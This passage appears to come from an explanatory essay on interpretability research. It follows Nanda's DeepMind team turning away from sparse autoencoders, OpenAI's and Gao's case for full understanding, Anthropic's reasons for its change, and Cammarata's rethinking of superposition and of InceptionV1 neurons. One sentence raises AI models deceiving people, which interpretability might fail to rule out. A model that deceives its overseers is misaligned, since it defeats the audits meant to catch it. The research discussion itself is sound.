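However, Nanda says his team has "quite a lot of autonomy", and the evidence he gives for changing his mind has little to do with Google's business. His team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year it tried to make them reproduce models' activations more accurately, and he felt he learned little from this. The team then tested whether the method was useful. It had expected detectors built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. In a talk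 on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the method was good for discovering unexpected things but did worse than simple techniques when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

Nanda's team also met obstacles that more effort might not remove. For example, when researchers disable one part of a language model, other parts sometimes compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did. Nanda still thinks some people should try to explain whole networks, but he no longer expects that work to prove that a model isn't deceiving anyone.

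OpenAI is the best evidence that company pressure does not explain everything. It also sells models, but it published its sparse-circuits study less than three weeks before DeepMind's announcement and called the work "a very ambitious bet". Gao then defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal reply to people who had changed course. He argued that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works. He also thought progress could be measured. A well-known 2022 study had needed more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team could explain behaviours of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

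Nanda's change therefore looks mostly like a response to disappointing results. Lindsey also mentions a lack of success, but most of Lindsey's reasons concern what Anthropic needs now, so company pressure probably mattered more at Anthropic. These needs are not purely commercial, since auditing models before release was among Olah's own reasons for doing the research in 2019. Still, a team with no model to release could have spent another 10 years on the same difficulties.

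The results may also change again. Cammarata now argues that he and Olah misread their main evidence for superposition, the car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons in InceptionV1. He has found no later neuron that reads the combination, and he knows of no second published example with the right structure. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in a language model with 32 billion parameters have one main job if their positive and negative sides are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also find neurons easier to interpret than earlier researchers had assumed. They did this work with safety uses in mind during an Anthropic fellowship, and published it 10 days before Lindsey's announcement.

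Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what he counts as one job. He also went back to InceptionV1, which Olah had proposed in 2020 as the first network to understand completely. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. He changed the design without making the network larger or changing the training data, and now finds 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. He says the redesigned network is the first non-trivial one he feels he mostly understands.
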